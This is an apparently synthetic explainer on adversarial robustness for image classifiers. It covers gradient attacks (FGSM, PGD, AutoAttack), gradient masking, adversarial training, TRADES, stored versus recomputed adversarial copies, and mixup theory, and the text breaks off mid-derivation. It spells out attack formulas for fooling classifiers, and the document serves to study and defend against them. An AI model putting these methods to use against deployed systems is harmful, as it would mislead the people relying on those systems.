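# Data augmentation for adversarial robustness

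## What are adversarial inputs, and why change the training data?

Data augmentation means adding altered or artificial examples to the data a machine-learning model learns from. Adversarial robustness is a model's ability to give correct answers even when someone alters its inputs to make it fail. Some defences try to improve robustness through the training examples, by adding perturbed copies of them, averaging pairs of them, or using information about which ones lie close together. Most of the research concerns programs that classify images.

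A classifier takes an input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and returns a score for each class on a fixed list. The class with the highest score is its answer. Training adjusts the classifier's internal numbers, called parameters, to reduce a loss, a number that is large when the scores favour a wrong class and small when they favour the right one. To do this, training uses the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises or falls as each parameter changes. The same calculation can be done for the pixels while the parameters stay fixed, and the gradient then shows whether to raise or lower each pixel value to increase the loss. Most attacks on classifiers start from this gradient.

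An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed so that a model makes a mistake, while the correct answer stays the same. In a well-known case from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted a photograph's pixel values by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record, which no person would notice. GoogLeNet, an image classifier built at Google, then changed its answer. According to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017), the photograph shows a panda, and GoogLeNet labeled the altered copy a gibbon.

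Goodfellow and colleagues attributed the effect to small changes adding up across a high-dimensional input. Suppose a classifier computes a weighted sum of n pixel values, with weights of average size m. An attacker who changes every value by a small amount ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, raises the sum by ε·m·n. This total can be large even when ε is tiny, because n is large. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of them cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change in the sum is only ε·m·√n, about 55 times smaller for such an image. Neural networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this near-linearity is enough to make them vulnerable to the same attack.

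### Threat models, budgets and accuracy

A claim of robustness means little without a stated threat model, meaning the limits on which changes an attacker can make, how large they can be, and what the attacker knows about the model. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change allowed. The most common measure of a change's size, written ℓ∞, is the largest shift in any one pixel value.

Defences are usually tested on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*). *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) publicly ranks defences on this dataset with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, which lets an attacker change every colour value in an image by up to eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. The budget is 4/255 for ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million larger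 training photographs in 1,000 classes.

These numbers are conventions, which researchers chose so that the right label should survive any allowed change. They do not describe what a real attacker would do. Croce and colleagues themselves call robustness to such small changes necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, since even simple detectors pick out the altered images almost every time, and that results on images as small as CIFAR-10's do not carry over to larger ones. This is a reason not to treat a benchmark score as a measure of security in practice. It is a weaker objection to comparing training methods under one fixed budget, which is the main use of the scores in this field.

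A white-box attacker has the model's full design and parameters and can compute its gradients. A black-box attacker lacks that access and must either use the model's outputs on chosen inputs or build adversarial examples against a substitute model and hope they transfer. They often do, because models with different designs and training data tend to fail on the same adversarial examples. Researchers usually test defences against white-box attacks because these are harder to resist.

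Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. Ideally, robust accuracy would account for every change the budget allows, but computing that exactly is intractable in general. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the model still classifies correctly. The result is an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking, as of April 2026, a network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy. The top entry, trained on adversarial examples, has 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy.

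### The attacks, and a way of fooling them

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes one step. If f is the classifier, x the input, y its correct label and L the loss, the altered input is

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

where ∇ₓ is the gradient with respect to the pixels. Every pixel moves by the full budget, up or down, whichever raises the loss. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method's design favours speed and that it does not look for the smallest change that would work.

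Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of the same kind, recomputing the gradient each time. After each step, it moves any pixel that exceeds the budget back to the limit. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better.

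In practice PGD can perform much worse than it should. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced its failures to the fixed step size and the usual loss function, and built AutoAttack to avoid them. AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images for which the earlier ones failed: two versions of PGD that set their own step sizes and use different losses, an attack that looks for the smallest change that alters the model's answer, and a black-box attack that needs no gradient. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with it. Robust accuracy was lower than the original papers had reported in all but two cases, and the drop exceeded 10% for 13 models.

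AutoAttack was meant as a minimum test for any new defence, and a stronger attack can reveal weaknesses it misses. One entry on the RobustBench list has a robust accuracy of 18.50% under the standard run, but only 7.40% under a heavier run with thirty restarts of the black-box attack.

Many of the inflated scores came from gradient masking, in which a model appears robust because it gives gradient attacks a poor signal, even though adversarial examples still exist. Croce and Hein give a simple example. Multiplying all of a classifier's output scores by a large constant leaves every answer unchanged, but on images it classifies correctly, the loss becomes so flat that the computer rounds the gradient to zero, leaving PGD no gradient to use. They found one published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its output scores by a constant was enough to make the attack work again.

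In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single year of a leading machine-learning conference, all claimed to be robust to white-box attacks. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the researchers broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two train on adversarial examples. The stronger of these, by Mądry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). This contrast is a large part of the case for working on the training data.

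Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs:

- a one-step attack beats a many-step one;
- a black-box attack beats a white-box one;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradients find none;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some images;
- a larger budget brings no more success.

Later researchers began treating the list as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that the list is unreliable as a test because the five signs do not cover every case of masking. A defence that shows none of them may still score well only because the attack followed a bad gradient.

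### From training points to the space around them

The ordinary way to train a classifier is empirical risk minimisation: choose the f with the lowest average loss over the n training examples,

empirical risk = (1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

This sum includes only the training points. *mixup* (Zhang, Cisse and colleagues, 2017) points out that a network with about as many parameters as there are training examples can make the sum very small by memorising them. Nothing in the formula constrains the network's answers a short distance from those examples, which is where adversarial examples lie.

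In 2000, Chapelle, Weston and colleagues, in *Vicinal Risk Minimization*, worked out an alternative that Vladimir Vapnik, one of the group, had sketched the year before. It replaces each training point with a distribution Pᵢ over the inputs in its vicinity, all of which keep the label yᵢ:

vicinal risk = (1/n) Σᵢ ∫ L(f(x), yᵢ) dPᵢ(x)

If Pᵢ puts all its weight on xᵢ, the vicinal risk equals the empirical risk. If Pᵢ is a bell curve centred on xᵢ, minimising the vicinal risk means training on noisy copies of xᵢ. If Pᵢ spreads over small shifts and rotations of a handwritten character, this is the usual data augmentation for images.

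The effect of adding noise to the training inputs can be worked out by hand for a linear predictor with weights w and a squared-error loss. Noise of variance σ² in every input coordinate shifts each prediction by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ²‖w‖², where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. When the squared error is averaged over the noise, the cross term vanishes and the variance remains, so the vicinal risk equals the empirical risk plus σ²‖w‖². Adding the noise is therefore equivalent to ridge regression, an old statistical method that penalises large weights.

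The defences differ mainly in how they define the vicinity. For perturbed copies, it is a region around a single example, and every point in it has that example's label. Mixup, the best-known way of training on mixtures, extends the vicinity along the line from one example towards another and shifts the label by the same proportion. Zhang, Cisse and colleagues criticised ordinary augmentation because someone has to know which changes are harmless for each kind of data, and because it does not model the space between examples of different classes.

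Neighbourhood-aware training uses the examples near a training point, and their labels, to decide how to treat it. Chapelle and colleagues had already moved towards this by setting the width of each bell curve from the average distance to the five closest training examples, which makes the curves broad where data are sparse and narrow where they are dense. They tested this on a breast-cancer dataset, without an attacker. With ten training examples, the error rate was 9.6% with adaptive widths, 10.8% with one fixed width, and 11.1% for a support vector machine, a standard classifier of the time. With 80 examples, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the error rates were 3.7%, 3.9% and 4.0%.

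### The average and the worst point

Vicinal risk is an average, so a classifier can have a low average loss around a training point and still fail at a point close by. An attacker needs only one such point, and looks for it instead of sampling the vicinity at random. Adversarial training therefore replaces the integral with a maximum, which gives a min-max objective that minimises the loss at the worst allowed point. Its training examples are adversarial examples recomputed against the current model at each step.

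Goodfellow and colleagues compared random noise with FGSM examples as training data on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, allowing each pixel to change by at most ε, a quarter of the brightness range. A network with no special training misclassified 89.4% of the digits altered by FGSM. Training on digits with random noise of exactly plus or minus ε on each pixel gave an error rate of 86.2%, and noise spread evenly between those limits gave 90.4%, so the noise made almost no difference. Training on FGSM examples reduced the rate to 17.9%. That figure overstates the benefit, since the test used the same one-step attack as the training, but the failure of random noise is hard to dismiss and fits the argument that random signs tend to cancel. Mixup and many neighbour-based methods also average over a vicinity, so they may not protect against an attacker who searches it.

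Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026), in *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, fit both approaches into one scheme that describes a training method by three choices. The first is a reference distribution, which may be the raw training points or an enriched version of them. The second is an ambiguity set, which contains the reference and any other distributions within some distance of it that are included in training. The third is a rule for deriving one objective from the set, such as taking the worst case. Vicinal risk minimisation and mixup both enrich the reference and leave it as the only member of the set, so the worst case and the average are the same. Adversarial training keeps the raw points and takes the worst case over small shifts of each input.

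The choices are separate, so a method can combine them, for instance by mixing examples and then perturbing the mixtures. Some combinations add nothing. For a linear predictor with squared-error loss, Hanselle and colleagues prove that mixup has the same solution as training on the raw points, though this can fail with another loss or a nonlinear model. They also compared the methods on CIFAR-10 images with everyday damage such as blur, noise and fog, choosing the settings on clean images. The error rate was 25.1% for ordinary training, 25.0% for vicinal noise, 23.0% for mixup and 19.5% for worst-case perturbation, so training against the worst point reduced errors even when the damage wasn't chosen to cause them.

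## How does training on perturbed inputs work?

The simplest way to perturb a training example is to add random noise, which needs no gradient and takes almost no computation. Training with noise did little to protect against FGSM on MNIST, and a short calculation shows why.

### Why random noise protects poorly

Take a linear classifier with 3,072 input values, and let the sign of its score decide between two classes. Suppose every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01 and the budget ε is 8/255, or about 0.0314. The worst perturbation then shifts the score by

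3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.96

Random-sign noise of the same size typically shifts it by only

√3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314 ≈ 0.017

This is the factor of √3,072, or about 55, mentioned earlier. If an image has a score of 0.5, the attacker can change the answer by moving each value about four of the 255 brightness steps. To shift the score by 0.5, noise would typically have to move each value about 230 steps, which would destroy the picture.

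The gap also makes noise less useful as training data, because the classifier learns from a perturbed copy only if the copy raises the loss. Suppose the loss is the squared error and the score for an image is exactly right. Noise then adds about 0.017², or 0.0003, to the loss on average, while the worst perturbation adds 0.96², or 0.93, which is 3,072 times as much. Training on noisy copies therefore changes the weights almost not at all. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that noise can even lower the loss, since it is as likely to move the score towards the right answer as away from it. They describe adversarial training as a search through the possible noisy copies for the few that are hard for the model to classify.

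Several theorems give the same square-root scaling. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) proves that a linear classifier with d input values withstands random uniform noise about √d times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation, up to constant factors. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, 2018) found this scaling for Gaussian noise and for uniform noise under a family of size limits that includes ℓ∞, provided the classifier's weights are random. *Robustness of classifiers* (2016) extends the result to nonlinear classifiers, as long as the decision boundary, the surface where the answer changes, curves only slightly. It also shows that an attacker who can search only within m randomly chosen directions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as large as the smallest adversarial one. With 3,072 input values,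 searching just 31 random directions cuts this ratio from about 55, the figure for random noise, to about 10.

Real networks behave in a similar way. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba et al., 2013) compared adversarial changes with Gaussian noise on MNIST digits with pixel values between 0 and 1. Adversarial changes with an average size of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

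### The min-max objective

If θ stands for the classifier's parameters and δ for the perturbation, the min-max objective of adversarial training is

min over θ of (1/n) Σᵢ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

The inner maximisation attacks the current classifier, and the outer minimisation trains the classifier on the perturbed inputs that the attack finds. Mądry and colleagues took this form from robust optimisation, a branch of mathematics with roots in the 1940s. It is appealing because a value near zero would mean that no allowed perturbation fools the classifier on the training images. In practice, training can't guarantee robustness, because an attack may miss the true maximum and because robustness on training images may not carry over to test images.

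For a linear classifier, the inner maximum has an exact formula. Let the label y be 1 or −1, let b be a constant added to the score, and let ‖w‖₁ be the sum of the absolute sizes of the weights. With the logistic loss, the usual choice for two classes, the worst-case loss on one example is

log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)))

In the example above, ε‖w‖₁ is 0.96, so an image is safe only if its score lies on the correct side of zero by more than 0.96. Training can achieve this by raising the scores of correct answers or by shrinking the weights.

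The formula resembles L1 weight decay, an older method that adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the loss. Weight decay penalises the weights however well the classifier is doing, whereas the adversarial term is inside the loss function, so its effect fades once the classifier is right by a large enough margin. Goodfellow and colleagues found that this difference matters on MNIST, where adversarial training worked well with ε at 0.25. Weight decay on the first layer left the network stuck at more than 5% error on its training set, even with a coefficient of only 0.0025.

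### The PGD training loop

Deep networks have no such formula, so adversarial training approximates the maximum with PGD. One step of the attack is

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x⁽ᵗ⁾), y)) )

where α is the step size and Π is the projection back into the budget. For an ℓ∞ budget, the projection treats each pixel value separately. Suppose a pixel has brightness 100 and the budget is 8, so the allowed range is 92 to 108. From a random start at 105, an upward step of 2 leads to 107. Another leads to 109, and the projection cuts this back to 108.

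The training loop then runs as follows:

1. Take a small batch of training images with their labels.
2. Move each image to a random point within its budget.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, take one step of size α, and project. Repeat this a fixed number of times.
4. Hold the resulting images fixed, keep their original labels, and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters.
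5. Update the parameters to lower that loss.
6. Discard the perturbed images and go on to the next batch.

When the same image comes up again, the training loop computes a new perturbation for it, from a new random start and against the updated classifier. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of size 2 with a perturbation limit of 8, on the brightness scale from 0 to 255. Each update therefore needs seven extra gradient computations, which is the main reason the method requires so much computation.

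Step 4 holds the worst perturbation fixed, even though it depends on the parameters. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions. If the parameters change slightly, the worst perturbation moves slightly too, but at a maximum this has almost no effect on the loss. The gradient at the worst perturbation is therefore also the gradient of the worst-case loss. The theorem does not strictly apply here, since neural networks have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. Mądry and colleagues relied instead on experiments in which the loss on adversarial examples fell steadily during training.

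### From a pool of examples to PGD

Szegedy and colleagues trained on adversarial examples in 2013. They found each example with a slow general-purpose optimiser, kept a pool of them, continually replaced a random part of the pool, and mixed it into the training set. A small MNIST network trained this way had a clean test error below 1.2%, compared with 1.6% for a network with weight decay alone. Clean accuracy improved only when they perturbed the outputs of the network's layers and trained the later layers on those perturbed outputs.

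The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes adversarial examples quickly enough to generate them at every training update. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the loss on each clean image and the loss on its FGSM copy, which lowered one MNIST network's error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%. When the adversarially trained network misclassified an FGSM example, its average confidence in the wrong answer was still 81.4%.

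In 2017, Mądry and colleagues showed that a network trained on FGSM examples can resist FGSM but not PGD. This can happen when the perturbation budget is large, because FGSM then produces a narrow set of examples that the network can learn to handle. Training on one-step examples can also make a network suddenly lose its robustness, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. When the budget is small, the loss is close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD find similar examples, so one-step training is a reasonable choice.

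They also found that robust classification needs a larger network. Ordinary training has to separate points, but adversarial training has to separate the boxes of allowed perturbations around them, which may require a much more complicated boundary. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes assigned every image to the same class, although networks of the same design were accurate after ordinary training.

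Their large CIFAR-10 network had 87.3% clean accuracy, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training. Its robust accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under the seven-step PGD used in training, and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues (2021), in *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness*, list the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack. That is nearly 30 points below the leading RobustBench entry of April 2026.

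### TRADES and its trade-off weight

The min-max objective uses one loss for two different goals, getting the original image right and keeping the answer stable around it. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separated them. They split the robust error, the share of inputs on which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer, into two parts:

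robust error = natural error + boundary error

The natural error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share of inputs that it gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so an attacker can push them across.

An artificial example shows how reducing natural error can conflict with reducing robust error. The inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between two classes every ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly has a natural error of 0, but its robust error is 100% because every input lies within ε of a boundary. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a natural error of 50%, and its robust error is also 50% because no attack can change its answer. Real image classes are much further apart, so the example proves only that a conflict is possible.

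The training method that came out of this analysis is called TRADES. Its loss for one example is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x′))

The first term of the TRADES loss is the ordinary loss on the clean image. The second compares the classifier's output on the clean image with its output on a perturbed copy, and the attack searches for the copy where the two differ most. The second term doesn't use the correct label, so it also works on unlabelled images. The difference is smallest at the clean image, so the gradient there is zero and the search cannot start from it. TRADES therefore adds a tiny amount of Gaussian noise before the first PGD step.

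The weight 1/λ sets how much stability counts relative to clean accuracy. Zhang and colleagues varied it for a mid-sized network on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 0.031 and a 20-step PGD attack:

| 1/λ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 0.4 | 87.91% | 41.50% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 2 | 85.22% | 48.22% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

As the weight rises, each point of clean accuracy lost brings a smaller gain in robust accuracy. Going from 0.1 to 1 lowers clean accuracy by 4.3 points and raises robust accuracy by about 18, while going from 1 to 5 lowers clean accuracy by 5.3 points and raises robust accuracy by only 6. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.1, clean accuracy fell only from 99.41% to 99.16% over the same range. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the digits are easier to classify.

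With a larger network and 1/λ set to 6, TRADES had 84.92% clean and 56.61% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The model by Mądry and colleagues had 87.30% clean accuracy and 47.04% robust accuracy under the same attack. With 1/λ set to 1, TRADES was more accurate than that model on both measures, at 88.64% and 49.14%. TRADES keeps most of its advantage in robust accuracy under AutoAttack, where Rebuffi and colleagues list it at 53.08%.

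It is less clear how much of the gain comes from the new loss. Rebuffi and colleagues also list a model that scored 53.42% with the older min-max objective. Its training was stopped early to avoid robust overfitting, a fall in robust test accuracy late in training. The main lasting contribution of TRADES may be the adjustable weight.

Zhang and colleagues also tested an earlier method that makes the perturbed copy with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack. This method had 94.64% clean accuracy but 0.15% robust accuracy.

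### Why stored copies go stale

Recomputing the adversarial examples at every training step takes a lot of computation. A shortcut is to train an ordinary classifier, attack it once, store the adversarial copies, and add them to the training set like any other augmented data. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) supplements another defence with stored copies because they require less computation.

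An adversarial example is specific to the classifier it was computed against, and training changes the classifier. In the linear example, the worst perturbation moves each value according to the sign of its weight. If retraining reverses the signs of half the weights, the stored perturbation raises the score through half of the inputs and lowers it equally through the other half, so it has no net effect and the loss on the stored copies is low. A new attack that follows the new signs still shifts the score by 0.96. Recomputing the copies for each batch prevents training from lowering the loss this way, because the new perturbations follow the new signs too.

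*Understanding Deep Learning defenses Against Adversarial Examples Through Visualizations* (2024) reports that retraining on stored adversarial examples stopped about 90% of those examples, but new ones were easy to make. Training on examples from other networks does not solve the problem either. Mądry and colleagues note that PGD reliably fools networks trained on adversarial examples from similar models.

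Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, compared the two approaches on census records, using them to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The attacker could change six numerical fields, such as age and working hours, by up to 0.3 standard deviations. For the stored version, Rivas and Frank attacked an ordinary classifier, saved ten adversarial copies of the data, and trained a new classifier on the originals and copies. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracy on each of the two classes, so random guessing scores 50%.

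| Training of a small neural network | No attack | PGD attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 78.27% | 62.75% |
| Stored adversarial copies | 78.61% | 4.45% |
| Recomputed adversarial copies | 77.53% | 74.20% |

The stored copies did far more harm than good, and this harm did not show in the clean results. Logistic regression, a linear classifier, followed the same pattern, with accuracy under attack of 29.58% for stored copies and 71.88% for recomputed ones.

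Staleness alone doesn't explain a score so far below guessing. The stored perturbations may also have given away the labels. A perturbation that pushes a record away from its correct class depends on that class, so copies from the two classes carry different patterns. A network can learn to predict the label from the pattern, and an attacker can then add the pattern of the wrong class. Rivas and Frank's comparison does not isolate the cause, and it covers one dataset with few fields that an attacker can change, so the size of the drop may differ for images.

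Training on stored copies can also look effective in a weak test. In *Streaming Adversarial Robustness in Fuzzy ARTMAP*, Cairns, Brito da Silva and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts inputs into stored categories and sees each training example only once, unlike a typical deep network. They tested every version with two kinds of attack and averaged accuracy over attack budgets from 0.05 to 0.35, counting only images that the classifier got right before the attack. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, training on stored copies gave 82.1% accuracy against adversarial examples transferred from another network, compared with 79.8% for no defence. Against white-box attacks on the finished classifier, it gave 14.9%, compared with 24.4% for no defence.

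On MNIST, plain training on recomputed copies also left this classifier with a lower score under white-box attack than it had with no defence, at 51.2% against 61.5%. The version that beat no defence on all four datasets, scoring 64.5% on MNIST, started with small perturbation budgets, moved on to larger ones, and trained only on adversarial examples that fooled the current model.

### Stored copies as extra data in particle physics

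Stored copies may still be useful for improving accuracy on unaltered inputs when training data are scarce. Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026), in *Shapes are not enough*, tried this in particle physics, where researchers train classifiers on simulated collisions and apply them to real ones. Researchers usually check a simulation by comparing the distribution of each measured quantity, and the correlations between pairs of quantities, with real data. Bechtle and colleagues designed an attack, CONSERVAttack, that changes simulated collisions so that the classifier errs while these distributions and correlations stay almost the same. Its limits on these changes therefore apply to the dataset as a whole, not to each input separately.

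In one task, researchers used classifiers to tell collisions that produced a Higgs boson from background events. To test augmentation when data is scarce, they cut the training set from about 150,000 events to 5,000. They trained a classifier on the reduced set, perturbed those same events to attack it, and added the perturbed copies that fooled it to the set. Each event yielded at most one copy, so the data at most doubled. They then trained a new classifier from scratch on the enlarged set.

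AUROC on unaltered test events rose in all ten runs, by about one percentage point on average. AUROC is the probability that the classifier scores a random Higgs event above a random background event. Because the test events were unaltered, this is a gain in clean performance rather than robustness, like the small improvements in clean error that Szegedy and Goodfellow found on MNIST. The experiment deliberately used little data, and Bechtle and colleagues warn that with enough data, adversarial training can make clean performance worse.

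Bechtle and colleagues tested robustness in a separate experiment with the full training set. Over ten rounds, they added more and more stored perturbed copies, all computed against the original classifier. The share of events whose predicted class changed under attack fell from about 70% to about 20% on average. These attacks came mostly from other networks with the same design but different random starting weights, and none targeted the retrained classifier. The team had started with white-box attacks but moved away from them, partly because truly robust networks proved very hard to build. The weaker test suits their purpose because errors in a simulation do not follow a classifier's gradients, but it doesn't show how the retrained classifier would fare against an attacker who can compute its gradients.

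## Does training on mixtures of examples make a classifier robust?

Mixing examples doesn't require running an attack during training, so it adds almost no computing time. It usually improves clean accuracy and makes one-step attacks less successful, but on its own it gives almost no protection against attacks that take many steps.

### Three ways to mix examples

Mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, draws two training examples at random, along with a weight λ between 0 and 1, and trains on

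x̃ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ

ỹ = λyᵢ + (1 − λ)yⱼ

Each label y is a list with one number per class, 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, so the average of two labels gives each class's share of the pair.

Take a photograph of a cat, a photograph of a dog, and λ = 0.7. If a pixel has brightness 200 in the first and 80 in the second, its brightness in the mixture is 0.7 × 200 + 0.3 × 80 = 164. The label is 0.7 cat and 0.3 dog. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for several classes, the loss on this mixture is

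−0.7 · log(p_cat) − 0.3 · log(p_dog)

where p_cat and p_dog are the probabilities that the classifier gives to the two classes. The loss is lowest, at about 0.61, when these are exactly 0.7 and 0.3. A classifier that gives 0.99 to cat and 0.01 to dog has a loss of 1.39. Mixup therefore penalises abrupt changes of confidence and favours a classifier whose probabilities change in a straight line from one training image to the other.

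Mixup draws the weight λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, where α controls how thoroughly the images mix. With α = 1, every value of λ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. With α = 0.2, about two-thirds of the mixtures are at least 90% one image. As α approaches 0, mixup approaches ordinary training. As α becomes very large, every mixture approaches an even average of two images.

Mixup became popular mainly because it improves clean accuracy. It lowered the clean error of ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 5.6% to 4.2% with α = 1, and that of the larger ResNet-101 on ImageNet from 22.0% to 20.8% with α = 0.2. Most of the benefit depends on mixing the labels too. When Zhang, Cisse and colleagues mixed CIFAR-10 images but gave each mixture the whole label of the image with the larger share, the error was 5.17%, compared with 5.18% for ordinary training and 4.24% for full mixup in that comparison. Mixing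 only images of the same class, or three or more images at a time, brought no further gain.

An average of two photographs looks like a double exposure, which is unlike anything the classifier will see in use. Verma, Lamb and colleagues (2018), in *Manifold Mixup*, apply the formula inside the network instead. A network processes an image in layers, each of which turns the output of the previous one into a new list of numbers, and the later lists tend to capture more abstract features. Manifold mixup has five steps:

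1. Pick a layer at random from a chosen set, which may include the input itself.
2. Run two batches of images through the network up to that layer.
3. Mix their internal numbers, and their labels, with the same λ.
4. Run the mixtures through the remaining layers.
5. Compute the loss and update all the parameters, including those before the mixing point.

Updating the earlier layers allows the network to remove contradictions between mixtures. The same point can be halfway between one pair of examples, where its label is half red and half blue, and near the blue end of the line between another pair, where its label is 95% blue. Mixup on pixels cannot avoid such conflicts because the pixels are fixed. With manifold mixup, the network can rearrange its internal representations so that each class varies in fewer directions and the conflicts disappear. Verma and colleagues observed this flattening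 on MNIST when they measured how much each class spread outside the direction in which it varied most. The spread was 78.7 for ordinary training, 66.9 for mixup and 41.0 for manifold mixup. On CIFAR-10, the clean error of a ResNet-18 was 4.83% with ordinary training, 3.82% with mixup and 2.95% with manifold mixup.

CutMix, which Sangdoo Yun and colleagues introduced in 2019, pastes a rectangle from one image onto another and averages the labels by area. In *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness*, Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues (2024) used a version in which λ is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the sides of the rectangle are √(1 − λ) times the sides of the image. For a 32-by-32 image and λ = 0.75, the rectangle measures 16 by 16 pixels, a quarter of the image, so the label is 75% the first class and 25% the second. Every pixel comes from a real photograph, and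 the classifier has to recognise each object from a partial view.

All three methods assume that the averaged label suits the mixture, but it may not if, for example, a blend of two images looks most like a third class. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-Training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, prove that mixup must assign some wrong labels unless the true class probabilities change linearly between examples. They also found that very long training with mixup lowers clean accuracy. Without other augmentation, the test accuracy of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 began to fall after about 200 passes through the data and continued to fall up to 1,600 passes, while ordinary training showed no such decline. They explain that the network first learns the pattern that most of the mixtures share and later fits the wrong labels.

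### The theory: mixing as a penalty on gradients

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues argued that mixup also helps against attacks because it makes the gradient smaller in the most plausible directions, those toward other training examples. They measured smaller gradients between training images after mixup than after ordinary training. In *How Does Mixup Help with Robustness and Generalization?*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020) formalized and proved this argument for two-class problems with the logistic loss.

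Their proof first gets rid of the mixed labels. The logistic loss depends linearly on the label, so the loss on a mixture is λ times its loss with the first label plus 1 − λ times its loss with the second. On average, this is the same as giving the mixture one whole label, and choosing the first example's label with probability λ. An example is then more likely to supply the label when it also supplies more of the image. With α = 1, the example that supplies the label makes up two-thirds of the mixture on average. Mixup is therefore equivalent to keeping each example's own label and moving the example part of the way towards another one:

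x̃ = xᵢ + (1 − λ)(r − xᵢ)

where r is a random training input and the expected value of the share 1 − λ, written E[1 − λ], is 1/3. In this form, mixup resembles training on noisy copies, except that the noise always points towards other training examples.

The next step is a Taylor expansion, which approximates the loss near xᵢ from its value, slope and curvature at xᵢ. Averaged over r and λ, the mixup loss becomes

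mixup loss ≈ ordinary loss + R₁ + R₂ + R₃

The penalty R₁ depends on the slope of the classifier's score f in the average direction of the other training examples. R₂ depends on the square of the slope in each of those directions, and R₃ on the curvature of f. Most image classifiers use ReLU units, which make f out of linear pieces, so its curvature is zero almost everywhere and R₃ is zero.

R₁ has a simple meaning if the training inputs average to zero, which one can arrange by subtracting the average image from all of them. The average move is then straight towards zero, by a third of the distance when α = 1. In a ReLU network without added constants, shrinking the input by a third also shrinks the score by a third. R₁ is the approximate rise in the loss that this causes. For a correctly classified input x, it equals

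E[1 − λ] · |p − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖ · ‖x‖ · |cos|

where y is the label, 0 or 1, p is the probability that the classifier gives to class 1, and cos is the cosine of the angle between the gradient ∇f(x) and x. The double bars stand for length, the square root of the sum of the squares.

The loss under attack has a similar expansion. If an attacker can move the input by a distance η, the best direction is along the gradient, and to a first approximation the loss rises by

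η · |p − y| · ‖∇f(x)‖

The two expressions are equal when

η = E[1 − λ] · ‖x‖ · |cos|

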